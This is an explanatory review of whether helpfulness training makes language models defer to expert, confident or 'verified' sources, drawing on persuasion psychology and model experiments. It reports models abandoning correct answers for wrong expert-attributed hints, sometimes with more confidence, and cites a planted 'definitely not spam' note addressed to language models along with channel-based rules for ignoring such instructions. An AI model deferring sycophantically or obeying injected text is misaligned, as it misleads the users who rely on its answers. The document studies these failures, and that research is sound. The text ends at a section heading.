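# Does training for helpfulness make language models defer to authoritative-sounding text of any origin?

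## What does the question mean, and how are models trained to be helpful?

Language models are programs that produce text by predicting what comes next. Most people know them as assistants that answer questions, and many of these assistants now work as agents that search the web, read files and run other programs before they reply. Suppose someone asks an agent when a museum closes. The agent gives the right time, then checks it with a web search, finds a page that lists a different time as "verified", and changes its answer. Kumar and Chopra (2026) use this case in *Authority Bias in Language Models* to describe a failure in which every part works as designed. The search tool worked correctly, but checking the answer introduced the error.

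*Source deference* means adopting a claim because a text attributes it to a source other than the user. *Sycophancy* means adopting or affirming the user's own view beyond what the evidence warrants. Some deference is sensible, since an agent that ignored every page it read would miss real changes, such as a museum's new hours. Deference becomes a problem when a model treats a word such as "verified" as a substitute for evidence. Many people suspect that helpfulness training teaches models this habit. Whether it does depends on what the training consists of and on which of several things "authority" means.

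### From base model to assistant

Developers first run a model over trillions of words and word fragments from web pages, books, code and encyclopedias, and adjust it until it predicts each next fragment well. The result is called a *base model*. Barolo (2026) explains in *From Tokens to Agents* that a base model completes text and does not follow instructions, so it continues a request as it would any other text. Researchers can still get answers from a base model by formatting the text so that an answer is the likely continuation. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) give the model a question, its lettered options and the word "Answer:", then measure the probability it assigns to each letter. This lets them put the same question to a base model and to the assistants that developers built from it.

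*Post-training* is all the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. It usually begins with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model continues to predict text, but the text now consists of prompts paired with good answers, such as a request to explain photosynthesis in simple terms followed by a clear explanation. InstructGPT, an early assistant from OpenAI, learned from roughly 13,000 such examples written by people, according to Barolo. Newer systems often use millions, including some written by machines. The model learns the form of a good reply from these examples. It may also learn how an assistant treats a document it is given, so deference could start at this stage, before anyone has compared two answers.

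In *preference training*, a model learns from comparisons between answers. A judge picks the best of two or more answers to the same prompt. In the classic method, developers use thousands of these choices to train a *reward model*, a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and gives a score estimating how much the judges would like the answer. The assistant is then trained by reinforcement learning. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely while limiting how far the assistant can drift from its earlier version. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, trains the assistant directly on the judges' choices, without a reward model.

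In mathematics and programming, developers can use reinforcement learning to reward correct answers without relying on anyone's approval. Barolo describes this as the main training for models that reason at length before they answer. OpenAI outlines the same sequence for the models in ChatGPT, from base model to supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning, with reward signals from several sources.

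What "helpful" means varies a good deal from one set of judges to another. For the public dataset *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), three to five people independently compared each pair of answers under written guidelines. Those who judged code had to consider whether it had enough comments to be readable, and those who judged other languages had to mark down replies in the wrong language. In another dataset, UltraFeedback, the judge was OpenAI's model GPT-4, which rated answers on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, according to *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025). OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* lists the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks of ordinary ChatGPT users among the company's training signals.

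Companies usually mean more by helpfulness than a click. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, rejects "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user" as an account of helpfulness. It asks Claude to attend to a person's deeper goals and long-term interests, and it explicitly warns against sycophancy. But training can only reward what its judges and checks detect. A judge with no time to look up the museum's hours might well prefer an answer that cites a verified page to one that contradicts that page.

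### Who is named, how it sounds, where it came from

The word "verified" on the museum page is an *authority cue*, a sign that a text deserves trust. Named experts, institutions and official formats are also authority cues. Many cues work by attribution, which means naming a speaker. For example, Yao and colleagues attribute the same answer to a professor who specialises in the topic, a stranger, and a stranger who is almost always wrong about such things.

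A claim's style is separate from its attribution. "I'm quite sure the answer is B" cites no authority and gives no reason. It uses *confident framing*, wording that presents a claim as certain, whoever makes it. Formatting a claim as a numbered notice, with fields for date and status, also changes its appearance without changing its author. Experimenters can vary attribution and style independently, since a claim from either a professor or a stranger can be worded tentatively or confidently.

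Neither one establishes a text's *provenance*, or where it came from. A model cannot observe provenance directly, but it does receive a label for each text's *channel*, the slot through which the text arrives. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of intended model behaviour, distinguishes system messages (from OpenAI), developer messages (from whoever built the application), user messages, the assistant's own messages and tool results. The application sets these labels, and the model cannot alter them. The museum page arrives as a tool result. Adding the line "a message from the museum's director" to the page would change its attribution but not its channel.

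Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) covers text in the user's turn that purports to come from Anthropic or from the business that deployed Claude. Claude should be wary of giving such text more trust than it gives a user, unless there is verification or some other clear indication that the user did not write it. Text that asks Claude to be more cautious is an exception, because Claude would accept that request from a user anyway.

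The channel a text arrives through doesn't always show where it came from, though. A user can paste a web page into a message without marking it as a quotation, and OpenAI lets developers submit "assistant" messages that no model wrote. In the experiments, Kumar and Chopra wrote the verification notes themselves, and Yao and colleagues wrote the remarks they attributed to a professor, so none of these texts came from a real authority. Such experiments measure how a text's *apparent* origin influences models.

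### Believing a claim and obeying a command

A web page can contain a claim ("the museum closes at five") or a command ("send your user to this ticket site"). Here, "believing" the claim means only that the model answers as if it were true, and "obeying" the command means that the model carries it out.

AI companies have written fairly detailed rules about which commands their models should follow. OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by channel, with system above developer, developer above user, and user above tool. Under the *Model Spec*, tool results and quoted text have no authority of their own, and the model should treat any instructions inside them as information. People can delegate authority to such text, sometimes implicitly. For example, someone who asks a coding assistant to add a feature presumably wants it to follow the instructions in the project's README file. Anthropic's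 rules are similar. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take into account that the email contains them, but decide what to do based on the guidance of the people it works for.

These rules determine who may give a model instructions, but they do much less to determine what it should believe. Anthropic asks the model to use judgement about that, reasonably trusting a well-established programming tool but being sceptical of low-quality websites. Kumar and Chopra point out that an agent could therefore refuse a document's request to override its instructions and still believe the document's false claims.

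The line between instructions and claims is not always clear. In one example in the *Model Spec*, a spam filter reads a comment promoting a digital coin. The comment includes a note to language models that it is "definitely not spam". OpenAI classifies this as a malicious instruction, but grammatically it is a claim, and a filter that accepted it would let the spam through.

### Measuring deference

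The simplest measure is the *flip rate*, the share of initially correct answers that change to the wrong answer a cue endorses. Kumar and Chopra ask each question with no source, with a verified source that endorses the right answer, and with the same source endorsing a wrong one. They count a flip when the model answers correctly without the source but gives the wrong answer when the source endorses it. Leaving out questions the model already had wrong isolates the harm, because a source that corrects a mistake is helpful.

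One experiment compares source deference with sycophancy by crediting the same wrong answer either to "the verified source" or to a user who says "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure". The two versions differ in more than the endorser, because "pretty sure" makes the user's endorsement slightly weaker.

A flip rate mixes two quantities: how hard the cue pushed, and how firmly the model held its answer beforehand. Yao and colleagues separate them with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. In their method,

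lead = ln(probability of the model's own answer ÷ probability of the suggested answer), before the cue

push = lead before the cue − lead after the cue

The lead, which they call a "gap", is the natural log of the ratio between the probabilities of the model's own answer and the suggested one. Suppose a model gives its own answer 80% and the suggested answer 10%. The ratio is 8 to 1, so the lead is ln 8, or about 2.08. If a cue shifts the probabilities to 60% and 30%, the ratio falls to 2 to 1 and the lead to about 0.69. The push is the difference between the two leads, about 1.39. The model still favors its own answer, so counting flips would miss the shift.

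If the model instead starts at 60% and 30%, the same push of 1.39 reverses the probabilities to 30% and 60%, and the answer flips. A flip to the suggested answer requires a push at least as large as the lead, so an assistant might flip less often than its base model only because its leads are larger. Yao and colleagues therefore sort questions into fifths by the size of the lead and compare responses within each fifth. They also include a sentence that mentions an option without endorsing it ("One of the listed options is B"), in case printing the letter is enough to make that option more probable.

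Lead and push come from a single letter in a multiple-choice test, and a model might behave differently if it reasoned at length before answering. Kumar and Chopra score freely written answers, partly because these are closer to ordinary use. Push is also undefined when a user objects without naming an alternative ("Are you sure? I don't think that's right."). In that case, Yao and colleagues count how often the model abandons its correct answer.

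### Three explanations

One explanation for deference is that training rewards answers that judges approve of. If judges tend to prefer answers that agree with them or rely on an impressive source, preference training will make such answers more common. Yao and colleagues describe this as a widely held account of sycophancy. It is less obvious whether this also explains deference to museum web pages, because the rewards don't come from the page.

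Deference could also come from the human text that base models learn from. In that text, people quote professors to settle arguments, and claims that follow "experts confirm" usually go unchallenged. A model that predicts such writing well will give an answer a higher probability when an authority endorses it, even if the model was never trained with rewards.

The last is *ordinary use of evidence*, with too much weight on some sources. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs, a piece of evidence adds the same amount to an answer's log-odds whatever the starting odds. If a source is four times as likely to name the suggested answer when that answer is true as when the model's own answer is true, its statement should add ln 4, or 1.39, the same as the push in the example above. The same push from a less reliable source would be too large. A fixed push also changes firmly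 held answers less often than loosely held ones. When a model gives up both equally readily, Yao and colleagues call the behaviour compliance rather than an evidence update.

| Explanation | Base models | The user against other sources | Weak against strong evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Little deference; it appears with preference training | The user has the strongest pull, as the person to please | A bare objection can work as well as a reason, even against a firm answer |
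| Human text | Deference already present, with experts above strangers | Each source has the standing that writers usually give it | Titles and confidence count even where they are poor guides to accuracy |
| Overweighted evidence | Deference wherever a model can use what it reads | The user is one source among many, ranked by apparent reliability | Better sources push harder and firm answers resist weak ones, but some sources get more than they deserve |

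The explanations can all be true. Approval and human text explain where a model learned to defer, while overweighted evidence describes how it responds to a cue of authority. A base model might learn from human writing to weigh sources fairly, and preference training might then make it give those cues too much weight.

Knowing when deference first appears in training helps to separate these explanations. If a base model already defers, training on approval cannot have been the origin, although later training may have amplified the deference. If deference first appears after supervised fine-tuning, the example answers are a more likely cause than the judges' preferences. Timing cannot distinguish imitation of human text from giving a title too much weight as evidence, since either could make a base model defer. To distinguish those two, a researcher has to use a source whose title and record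 conflict, for instance by quoting a professor who is wrong nine times out of ten. A model that weighs evidence should go by the record, while one that reproduces the habits of human writing may keep following the title.

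## How do people respond to expert, confident and official-sounding sources?

If models learned deference from human writing, the people who wrote it should show deference too. In early experiments, psychologists put famous names on statements and asked people whether they agreed. People usually agreed more when the name was more prestigious, but their answers may only have reflected what they thought of the name. Yale psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss avoided this problem by asking for opinions without mentioning any source.

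### The same article under two names

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave history students a booklet of four articles on current controversies, each attributed at the end to an author or publication. One article discussed whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine. Some students read it under the name of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class considered trustworthy, and others under that of the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which only 1% did. The students gave their opinions five days before reading, immediately afterwards and four weeks later.

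Right after students read an article, the share of opinions that had moved towards its conclusion, minus the share that had moved away, was 23.0% when the article carried a trusted name and 6.6% when it carried a distrusted one. These figures cover 61 students, who read four articles each, and the results varied considerably by topic. The net shift was zero when an article on submarines was attributed to *Pravda*. An article on the future of cinemas produced a slightly larger net shift when attributed to a movie-gossip columnist than to *Fortune* magazine.

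The students learned about the same number of facts from trusted and untrusted sources. But among those who had not already held the article's view, 50% thought its conclusion was justified when the source was trusted, compared with 37% when it was not.

Later research found a moderate effect. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* cites a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many experiments, that compared attitudes immediately after a message. Credible sources changed attitudes by 0.35 to 0.42 standard deviations more than less credible ones did. If attitudes follow a bell curve, a random reader of the credible version would be more persuaded than a random reader of the other version about 60% of the time.

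Hovland and Weiss attributed every article to a source, so they could not tell whether trusted sources increased persuasion or distrusted sources reduced it. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, pooled experiments that included messages with no source. Messages from trusted sources were more persuasive than messages from distrusted ones, but no more persuasive than messages with no source. They propose that readers assume a source is credible unless they learn otherwise. An experimenter who compares only an expert with a distrusted source could therefore mistake distrust of that source for deference to the expert.

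### The fading of the source

After four weeks, the gap between Hovland and Weiss's trusted and distrusted sources had vanished. The net change had fallen from 23.0% to 12.3% for trusted sources and risen from 6.6% to 14.0% for distrusted ones. Researchers call this kind of delayed rise the *sleeper effect*. Forgetting the source probably doesn't fully explain it, because more than half the students could still name the source after four weeks. Hovland and Weiss concluded that students no longer readily connected the message with its source. A student might remember reading about submarines in *Pravda* but no longer think of *Pravda* when submarines came up.

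Kumkale and Albarracín tested the sleeper effect, in which a doubted message becomes more persuasive over time, on 72 data sets from 24 reports. Agreement with trusted sources fell by 0.21 standard deviations over time. Agreement rose by 0.08 among people given a reason to doubt the message, such as a distrusted source or a note that the message was false. It rose by the same amount among people who had read no message, so the average result gives no evidence that doubted messages become more persuasive. The gap between trusted and doubted messages narrows mostly because trusted sources lose their advantage.

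Agreement did grow over time, by 0.25, when people had both the motivation and the ability to think about a message and learned of the reason for doubt only after reading it. The growth came mostly from notes calling the message false (0.22), with almost none from distrusted sources (0.02). Timing may explain part of this difference, because the notes always came after the message, while the sources often came before it. The experiments were also small, typically with 27 people per group.

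Weak messages from credible sources can also become more persuasive with time, as Albarracin, Kumkale and Vento (2017) describe in *How People Can Become Persuaded by Weak Messages Presented by Credible Communicators*. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* reports that warning labels on false news help briefly before the reader's bias returns, which is the problem the original theory predicted.

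### When people read the name instead of the argument

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's *elaboration likelihood model*, from around 1980, explains why who is speaking matters more in some situations than in others. People who take the model's central route to a changed mind work through the arguments, while those who take the peripheral route rely on a cue such as the speaker's expertise or looks, without much thought about the issue. People take the central route when they have both a reason and the ability to think hard. Attitudes they form that way tend to last longer and to predict their behaviour better.

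Shelly Chaiken's *heuristic-systematic model* makes a similar distinction between thorough "systematic" thinking and simple rules, or heuristics. *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken and Ledgerwood, 2012) gives the examples "experts know best", "consensus implies correctness" and "argument length equals argument strength". In this model, people compare how confident they are with how confident they want to be, and prefer the least effort that closes the gap. Someone idly wondering whether coffee is bad for the heart may be satisfied with one doctor's opinion, while a heart patient would probably want to know the doctor's reasons.

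The two models differ mainly over whether both kinds of thinking can happen at once. Chaiken's model has always allowed this, so the effects of a name and an argument can add up, cancel out or interact. Petty and Cacioppo first described more of a trade-off, but later versions of their model also allow both at once.

Chaiken's model also distinguishes between motives. People who want to be right may follow an expert, while people who want to make a good impression may follow the rule "go along to get along" and agree with whoever they are talking to. An observer who saw only their answers would see deference in both cases.

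The best-known test comes from Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*. They played 145 University of Missouri students a recording that argued for a compulsory final exam in each student's main subject. Half the students heard that the exam might start the following year, when it could affect them, and half heard that it might start in ten years. The experimenters credited the proposal either to a national commission chaired by a Princeton professor or to a class at a local high school. Some students heard eight strong arguments with statistics, while others heard eight weak ones that relied on opinion and anecdote, such as a mention of the author's friend who had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious job.

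The table gives the students' average agreement in standard scores, where a difference of 1 is one standard deviation. Students who heard no recording averaged −0.18.

| When the exam might start | Source | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | Commission | 0.64 | −0.38 |
| Next year | High-school class | 0.61 | −0.58 |
| In ten years | Commission | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| In ten years | High-school class | −0.12 | −0.64 |

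For students who might have to sit the exam, strong arguments raised agreement by about 1.1 on average, and the commission's name raised it by only 0.1. When the exam was ten years off, strong arguments raised agreement by about 0.3 and the commission's name by about 0.7. These students, who had nothing at stake, agreed with the commission almost as much when its arguments were weak as when they were strong.

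Other experiments found the same pattern with different cues. Chaiken (1980) found that a likeable speaker persuaded uninvolved people, while involved people responded to the number of arguments. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann's *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness* found that famous athletes had more effect on students with little interest in the advertised product. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman reasonably objected to Chaiken's design because people can count arguments without thinking about them, so they varied the quality of the arguments and kept the number fixed.

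### When the name changes how people read

A source can also influence people who do read carefully. Chaiken and Maheswaran (1994), in *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing*, varied the importance of the task, the credibility of the source and whether the message was clearly strong, clearly weak or ambiguous. When the task was unimportant, credibility alone determined people's attitudes, even if the message was clearly weak.

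When the task was important, the effect of the source's credibility depended on the message. If the message was clear and contradicted what people expected from the source, as when a credible source gave weak arguments, they judged by the arguments alone. If the arguments and the source's credibility agreed, each influenced people separately. If the message was ambiguous, credibility also changed what people thought of the content, so the same mixed evidence seemed stronger from a credible source. These people had read the evidence and might well have said that it convinced them.

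A source can still influence people when the arguments are clear. In an experiment in *Ambivalent Stereotypes and Persuasion*, readers rated the strongly argued features of a product at 6.27 on average and the weakly argued ones at 3.96, so they evidently paid attention to the arguments. They still gave higher ratings when the endorsers belonged to a group with a reputation for competence rather than warmth (5.61 against 4.52).

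### How well do these theories hold up?

A weakness of the 1981 experiment is that students rated the commission as only slightly more qualified than the high-school class, at 6.8 against 5.7 on an 11-point scale. Argument quality affected these ratings more, with speakers scoring 7.6 when their arguments were strong and 4.9 when they were weak. Students seem to have judged the source partly by what it argued. *On the Interplay between Heuristic and Systematic Processes in Persuasion* uses this possibility to propose an alternative account, in which careful listeners first infer from the arguments that the speaker is an expert, then trust the speaker for that reason. Some of the apparent effect of good arguments would then be an effect of perceived expertise.

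*Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016) repeated a 1983 experiment on *need for cognition*, which is how much a person enjoys thinking. Petty and Cacioppo's theory predicts that strong arguments should have a larger advantage over weak ones among people who enjoy thinking more. Across 2,365 participants, strong arguments were more convincing than weak ones, but the study did not find the predicted larger advantage among people who enjoy thinking more. FORRT's public atlas of replications lists the outcome as mixed in its entry *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*.

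Petty and Cacioppo objected to how Many Labs 3 ran the experiment. In 2017, Luttrell, Petty and Xu compared that procedure with a revised one, and only the revised one reproduced the original pattern, as *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* (2017) recounts. The effect may therefore be real but depend on details of the procedure. Neither replication varied the source, so they test the theory behind the 1981 experiment, not its finding about experts.

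The idea of two separate routes also faces a theoretical objection. In *Persuasion by a Single Route* (1999), Kruglanski and Thompson argue that a source's name and an argument are both evidence. "An expert supports the exam" and "the exam raised test scores elsewhere" each give a listener a reason to agree, if the listener accepts that experts are usually right or that test scores matter. On this view, cues seemed to work differently from arguments only because experimenters made the cues short and simple and the arguments long. This is a human version of the "ordinary use of evidence" explanation, and it makes reliance on experts reasonable in principle. Whether a person relies on them too much then depends on how accurate the experts are, which few persuasion experiments measure.

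### Confidence and its price

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers*, asked people to evaluate two hypothetical financial advisers who had estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One gave moderate probabilities that matched how often the stocks rose, and the other gave extreme, overconfident ones. People tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. Price and Stone use the term *confidence heuristic* for this tendency to take confidence as a sign of knowledge.

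Trusting confident people is often sensible, since people who know more about something usually feel surer of it. It goes wrong when someone's confidence exceeds their knowledge. Tone of voice can also signal confidence. Vaughan-Johnston (2024), in *Falling vocal intonation signals speaker confidence and conditionally boosts persuasion*, found that a falling pitch makes a speaker sound more confident, but more persuasive only under some conditions.

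People do penalise misplaced confidence when they can see it. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007), people judged witnesses in a trial. Confident witnesses seemed more credible at first. When a witness made an error, they lost more credibility if they had been sure of what they said, and a less confident witness could end up more credible than a confident one. The listeners were judging *calibration*, the match between how sure someone is and how often they are right. Overconfidence is probably harder to recognise in a set of stock forecasts than in a witness who swears to something false.

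### Obeying without believing

The experiments above measured belief, but people can also follow an order without changing their beliefs. In Stanley Milgram's *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), a scientist at Yale ordered volunteers to give another man increasingly strong electric shocks whenever he made a mistake in a memory test. The shocks were fake, and the man was an accomplice. Of the 40 volunteers, 26 continued to the last switch, marked 450 volts.

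In Milgram's later experiments, only about a fifth of volunteers gave the strongest shock when the scientist left the room and gave his instructions by telephone. The proportion was similar when the orders came from someone who appeared to be another volunteer. Obedience therefore depended on both the scientist's standing and his presence.

*An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships* (Hofling et al., 1966) shows that an official-sounding voice can lead people to break safety rules. A stranger telephoned nurses on duty at a hospital, introduced himself as a doctor and ordered 20 milligrams of an unfamiliar drug for a patient. The label gave 10 milligrams as the maximum daily dose, and hospital rules did not allow such orders by telephone. Even so, 21 of the 22 nurses set out to give the drug before an observer stopped them.

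*Hospital Nurses' Compliance with Medication Overdose Orders* (Rank and Jacobson, 1977) found nearly the opposite of Hofling's result. Unlike Hofling's nurses, these nurses knew the drug, Valium, well enough to recognise a dangerous order, and they could check it with colleagues. Only 2 of 18 were ready to give the overdose, even though the caller used the name of a doctor at the hospital and so should have seemed more legitimate than Hofling's stranger.

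Researchers have also questioned whether Milgram's volunteers were obeying in the usual sense. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that the volunteers continued because they identified with the scientist and thought the research worthwhile, which they call *engaged followership*. Some evidence comes from the scripted prompts the scientist used when someone hesitated. In a partial repetition of the experiment, Burger, Girgin and Manning (2011) found that nobody continued after the prompt that most resembled an order: "You have no other choice, you must go on." Appeals to the needs of the experiment worked better.

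Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2020) reanalysed Milgram's records and found that volunteers who thought the shocks were real were more likely to refuse. Some of those who obeyed had evidently guessed that nobody was getting hurt, so 26 out of 40 is not the share of people who accept an authority's word.

### How people remember where they heard something

To discount a claim from a bad source, a person has to remember where the claim came from. Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993), in *Source Monitoring*, argue that people infer a memory's origin from its qualities, rather than retrieving a stored label. For instance, vivid sights and sounds suggest that an event really happened, while a memory of effortful thinking suggests that the person imagined it or worked it out. People usually make this inference quickly and without noticing, but sometimes they check it by reasoning about whether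 the memory is plausible.

People can infer the wrong source for an idea even when they remember its content well. They may later think an idea from a gossip column came from a newspaper or from their own experience. *The Trajectory of Truth* applies the same reasoning to the *illusory truth effect*, the tendency to find a statement more believable after encountering it before. People who recognise a statement but have forgotten its source may credit it to a more reliable one.

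People can apparently know where a claim came from but not use that knowledge until something prompts them to. In an eyewitness experiment by Lindsay and Johnson (1989), people who had read a misleading description of a scene often said they recognised objects that appeared only in the description. They made far fewer such mistakes when asked where they had encountered each object. In a persuasion experiment, Kelman and Hovland (1953) reminded some participants of the distrusted source just before the delayed test. Kumkale and Albarracín calculated that agreement fell by 0.21 standard deviations over the delay with the reminder and rose by 0.11 without it. The samples were too small for either change to be reliable alone, but both were in the direction Hovland and Weiss had predicted.

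### Are people gullible?

Dan Sperber and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that people are selective about what they believe, although these experiments could suggest that people trust anyone with a title and a confident voice. Their argument is evolutionary. Speakers can gain by misleading listeners, and if listeners lost more than they gained from communication, they would eventually stop listening. Since people depend heavily on communication, they must have ways of filtering what they hear.

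Sperber and colleagues describe two such filters. The first is people's judgment of whether the speaker is competent and means well. Even young children prefer to learn new words from someone who has named familiar objects correctly. The second is a comparison of the claim with what they already believe. When the two conflict, people may reject the claim, or change their minds if the source is good enough.

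Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, extends the case in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), pointing out that most attempts at mass persuasion fail. In a pooled analysis of field experiments on American general elections, Kalla and Broockman (2018) estimated that campaign contact had an average effect of zero on voters' choice of candidate. When people estimate a quantity and then see someone else's estimate, they typically move only about a third of the way towards it, even though the average of the two is usually more accurate. In Mercier's view, people more often err by trusting too little than by trusting too much. If that is right, a model that gives up a firm answer because a page is labelled "verified" is doing something people mostly don't do.

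The laboratory results are more compatible with Mercier than they may seem. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman's students followed the commission when the exam would never affect them, so a mistake would have done them no harm. Chaiken and Maheswaran's readers rejected a credible source when its arguments were clearly bad and the task mattered.

But both filters depend on what the listener already knows. Someone who knows nothing about the subject cannot check the content, and someone who knows nothing about the speaker's record has to rely on credentials and manner, which are easy to fake. Hofling's nurses were in roughly that position, since the drug was unfamiliar and they had never heard the caller's voice. They could have checked the order against the maximum dose on the label, but nearly all of them set out to give more than that.

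## Does naming an expert or a trusted source change a model's answer?

Hovland and Weiss gave students the same article attributed to two different sources. This method suits language models better than people, because a researcher can ask a model the same question many times, changing only the name, and no memory carries over between attempts. Most such experiments on models find that the name changes some answers, but their results differ on which names have an effect and how large it is.

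### The same hint from a student and a physician

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, tested 11 open models on four sets of exam questions, one in algebra, one in law and two in medicine. Each question appeared in nine versions, one without a hint and eight ending with a one-line hint that one of four people endorsed either the right answer or a wrong one. The hints gave no reasons and were all worded like this one: "A person who is Professor thinks the answer is B." In medicine the four people were a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief resident and a board-certified physician. In algebra they ranged from a high-school student to a professor, and in law from an undergraduate to a senior legal counsel.

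The table shows, in percentage points, how hints changed three models' accuracy on MedQA, one of the medical sets. Without hints, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 got 54% right, Gemma 2 got 62% and Qwen2.5 got 52%.

| Who gives the hint | DeepSeek-R1, right hint | DeepSeek-R1, wrong hint | Gemma 2, right hint | Gemma 2, wrong hint | Qwen2.5, right hint | Qwen2.5, wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
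| First-year student | −12.7 | −1.9 | −8.3 | +2.4 | +6.2 | +18.1 |
| Third-year student | −4.9 | −3.3 | +1.0 | −0.6 | +16.7 | +15.2 |
| Chief resident | +11.6 | −9.3 | +6.7 | −3.8 | +19.6 | +9.4 |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 | +27.3 | −22.5 | +39.3 | −6.3 |

Higher-ranking people had more influence, whether the answer they endorsed was right or wrong. DeepSeek-R1 kept its original answer on 80% of questions when a first-year student endorsed a wrong one, but on only 39% when a physician did. Most of the increase in influence came between the chief resident, who is already a doctor, and the board-certified physician.

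Qwen2.5 answered medical questions more accurately with a student's wrong hint than with no hint. The wrong hint is unlikely to have given it useful medical knowledge, so adding a line after the question probably changed how the model responded, regardless of whom the line named. Comparing two endorsers controls for this effect because both prompts contain the added line. In all three models, accuracy was 24 to 34 points lower with a physician's wrong hint than with a first-year student's.

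DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 2 also did worse when a first-year student endorsed the *right* answer, so a beginner's endorsement apparently counted mildly against an answer. Mammen and colleagues describe this effect on DeepSeek-R1 as near zero, but their full results show a drop of 12.7 points.

The experiment also measured *entropy*, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer and high when it spreads the probability out. On MedQA, DeepSeek-R1's entropy rose by 0.13 when a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer but fell by 0.26 when a physician did. With the physician's endorsement, the model got only 19% of questions right, so most of its extra confidence was in wrong answers. An application that sends only uncertain answers to a human reviewer would miss many of these errors. Not every model became more confident when an expert endorsed a wrong answer. On algebra,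 a small Qwen3 model's entropy rose when the endorsement came from a professor.

Four of the 11 models had been trained to reason at length before answering, and they followed wrong hints about as readily as the others. Phi-4-Reasoning scored 70% on MedQA without a hint and 38 points lower with a wrong hint attributed to a physician. But the experimenters read each answer directly from the probabilities of the option letters, so no model wrote out its reasoning first. Training a model to reason evidently doesn't remove deference by itself, though working through the problem before answering might.

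Hints changed answers most often in algebra, even though algebra answers can be proved. Without hints, the models got only 18% to 36% of the algebra questions right, and guessing among five options would get 20%. A model that is nearly guessing barely favors one option over the others, so a hint can easily change its answer.

Mammen and colleagues then looked for the effect inside the models. They wrote correct answers to the same questions in the styles of a professor and a high-school student, without mentioning either. They used the average difference in a model's internal activity between the two sets as a direction representing expertise. Subtracting this direction while the model answered made physicians' wrong hints less effective, and adding it made hints from low-ranking people more effective. The models therefore seem to represent a title and an expert's writing style in partly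 the same way, although the analysis of where in the network this happens is preliminary.

The graded effect fits two of the three explanations equally well. Physicians know more medicine than students, so a model should follow them more often whether it weighs evidence or imitates human writing. It is less clear why rewarding a model for pleasing the user would make it rank other people so finely by expertise.

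### Experts, friends and other models

Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, varied the size of the group behind a hint as well as its standing. They gave Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1 yes-or-no questions testing reading comprehension, general knowledge that takes several steps of reasoning, and moral judgement. Each question came with a line crediting an answer to between one and nine experts, friends or other language models, such as "I asked 9 domain experts the same question and they all answered NO." Every kind of group was right half the time, but the models could not learn this because they received each question separately.

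When nine experts gave a wrong answer to a reading question, the models gave the same wrong answer 37% of the time. When the wrong answer came from nine other language models, the rate was 16%. The rates were 39% and 16% on multi-step questions, and 64% and 39% on moral questions. Friends had about as much influence as other language models.

Some of these answers would have been wrong anyway, since the models missed 10% to 12% of the reading questions without any hint. Hints attributed to nine friends or nine language models therefore added only about five percentage points to the error rate on that task, while hints attributed to nine experts added about 25.

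Bajaj and Tiganj could also measure how far a group shifted Llama's log-odds toward the group's answer. On reading questions where the group was wrong, the average shift was 7.97 for nine experts, 3.70 for nine language models and 2.31 for nine friends. The friends multiplied the odds of their answer over the alternative by about 10, and the experts by about 2,900. A model can keep its original answer after a shift as large as the experts' only if it was almost certain to begin with. Larger groups also produced larger shifts.

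In a second experiment, a human and another language model gave the tested models opposite answers to the same question. The tested models rarely changed their own answers. On reading questions, they did so about 7% of the time when the human was an expert and 4% when the human was a friend. When they did change, they switched to the expert's answer 91% of the time on reading questions, 95% on multi-step questions and 81% on moral ones. They switched to the friend's answer only 40%, 38% and 28% of the time, siding more often with the other language model.

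According to the paper's subtitle, human experts matter more than other language models, but the results suggest that the label "expert" matters much more than "human". Labeling a source as a friend gave it no advantage, even though friends are human too. An AI system with a reputation for expertise might influence models as much as a human expert does, but the experiment didn't include one. The weak effect of friends is also weak evidence against approval-seeking as the main cause of deference. If models deferred mostly to please the user, one might expect them to defer more to the user's friends than to another chatbot.

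*Belief in Authority* (2026) compared three sources of authority: expertise, personal standing that others admire, and formal power over others. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 played characters in 12-turn conversations, and those with expertise or personal standing influenced the other characters more than those with formal power did. Characters with authority had to state a clear position to have influence, and they prevailed largely because they stuck to it while the others were flexible.

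### Labels on conflicting documents

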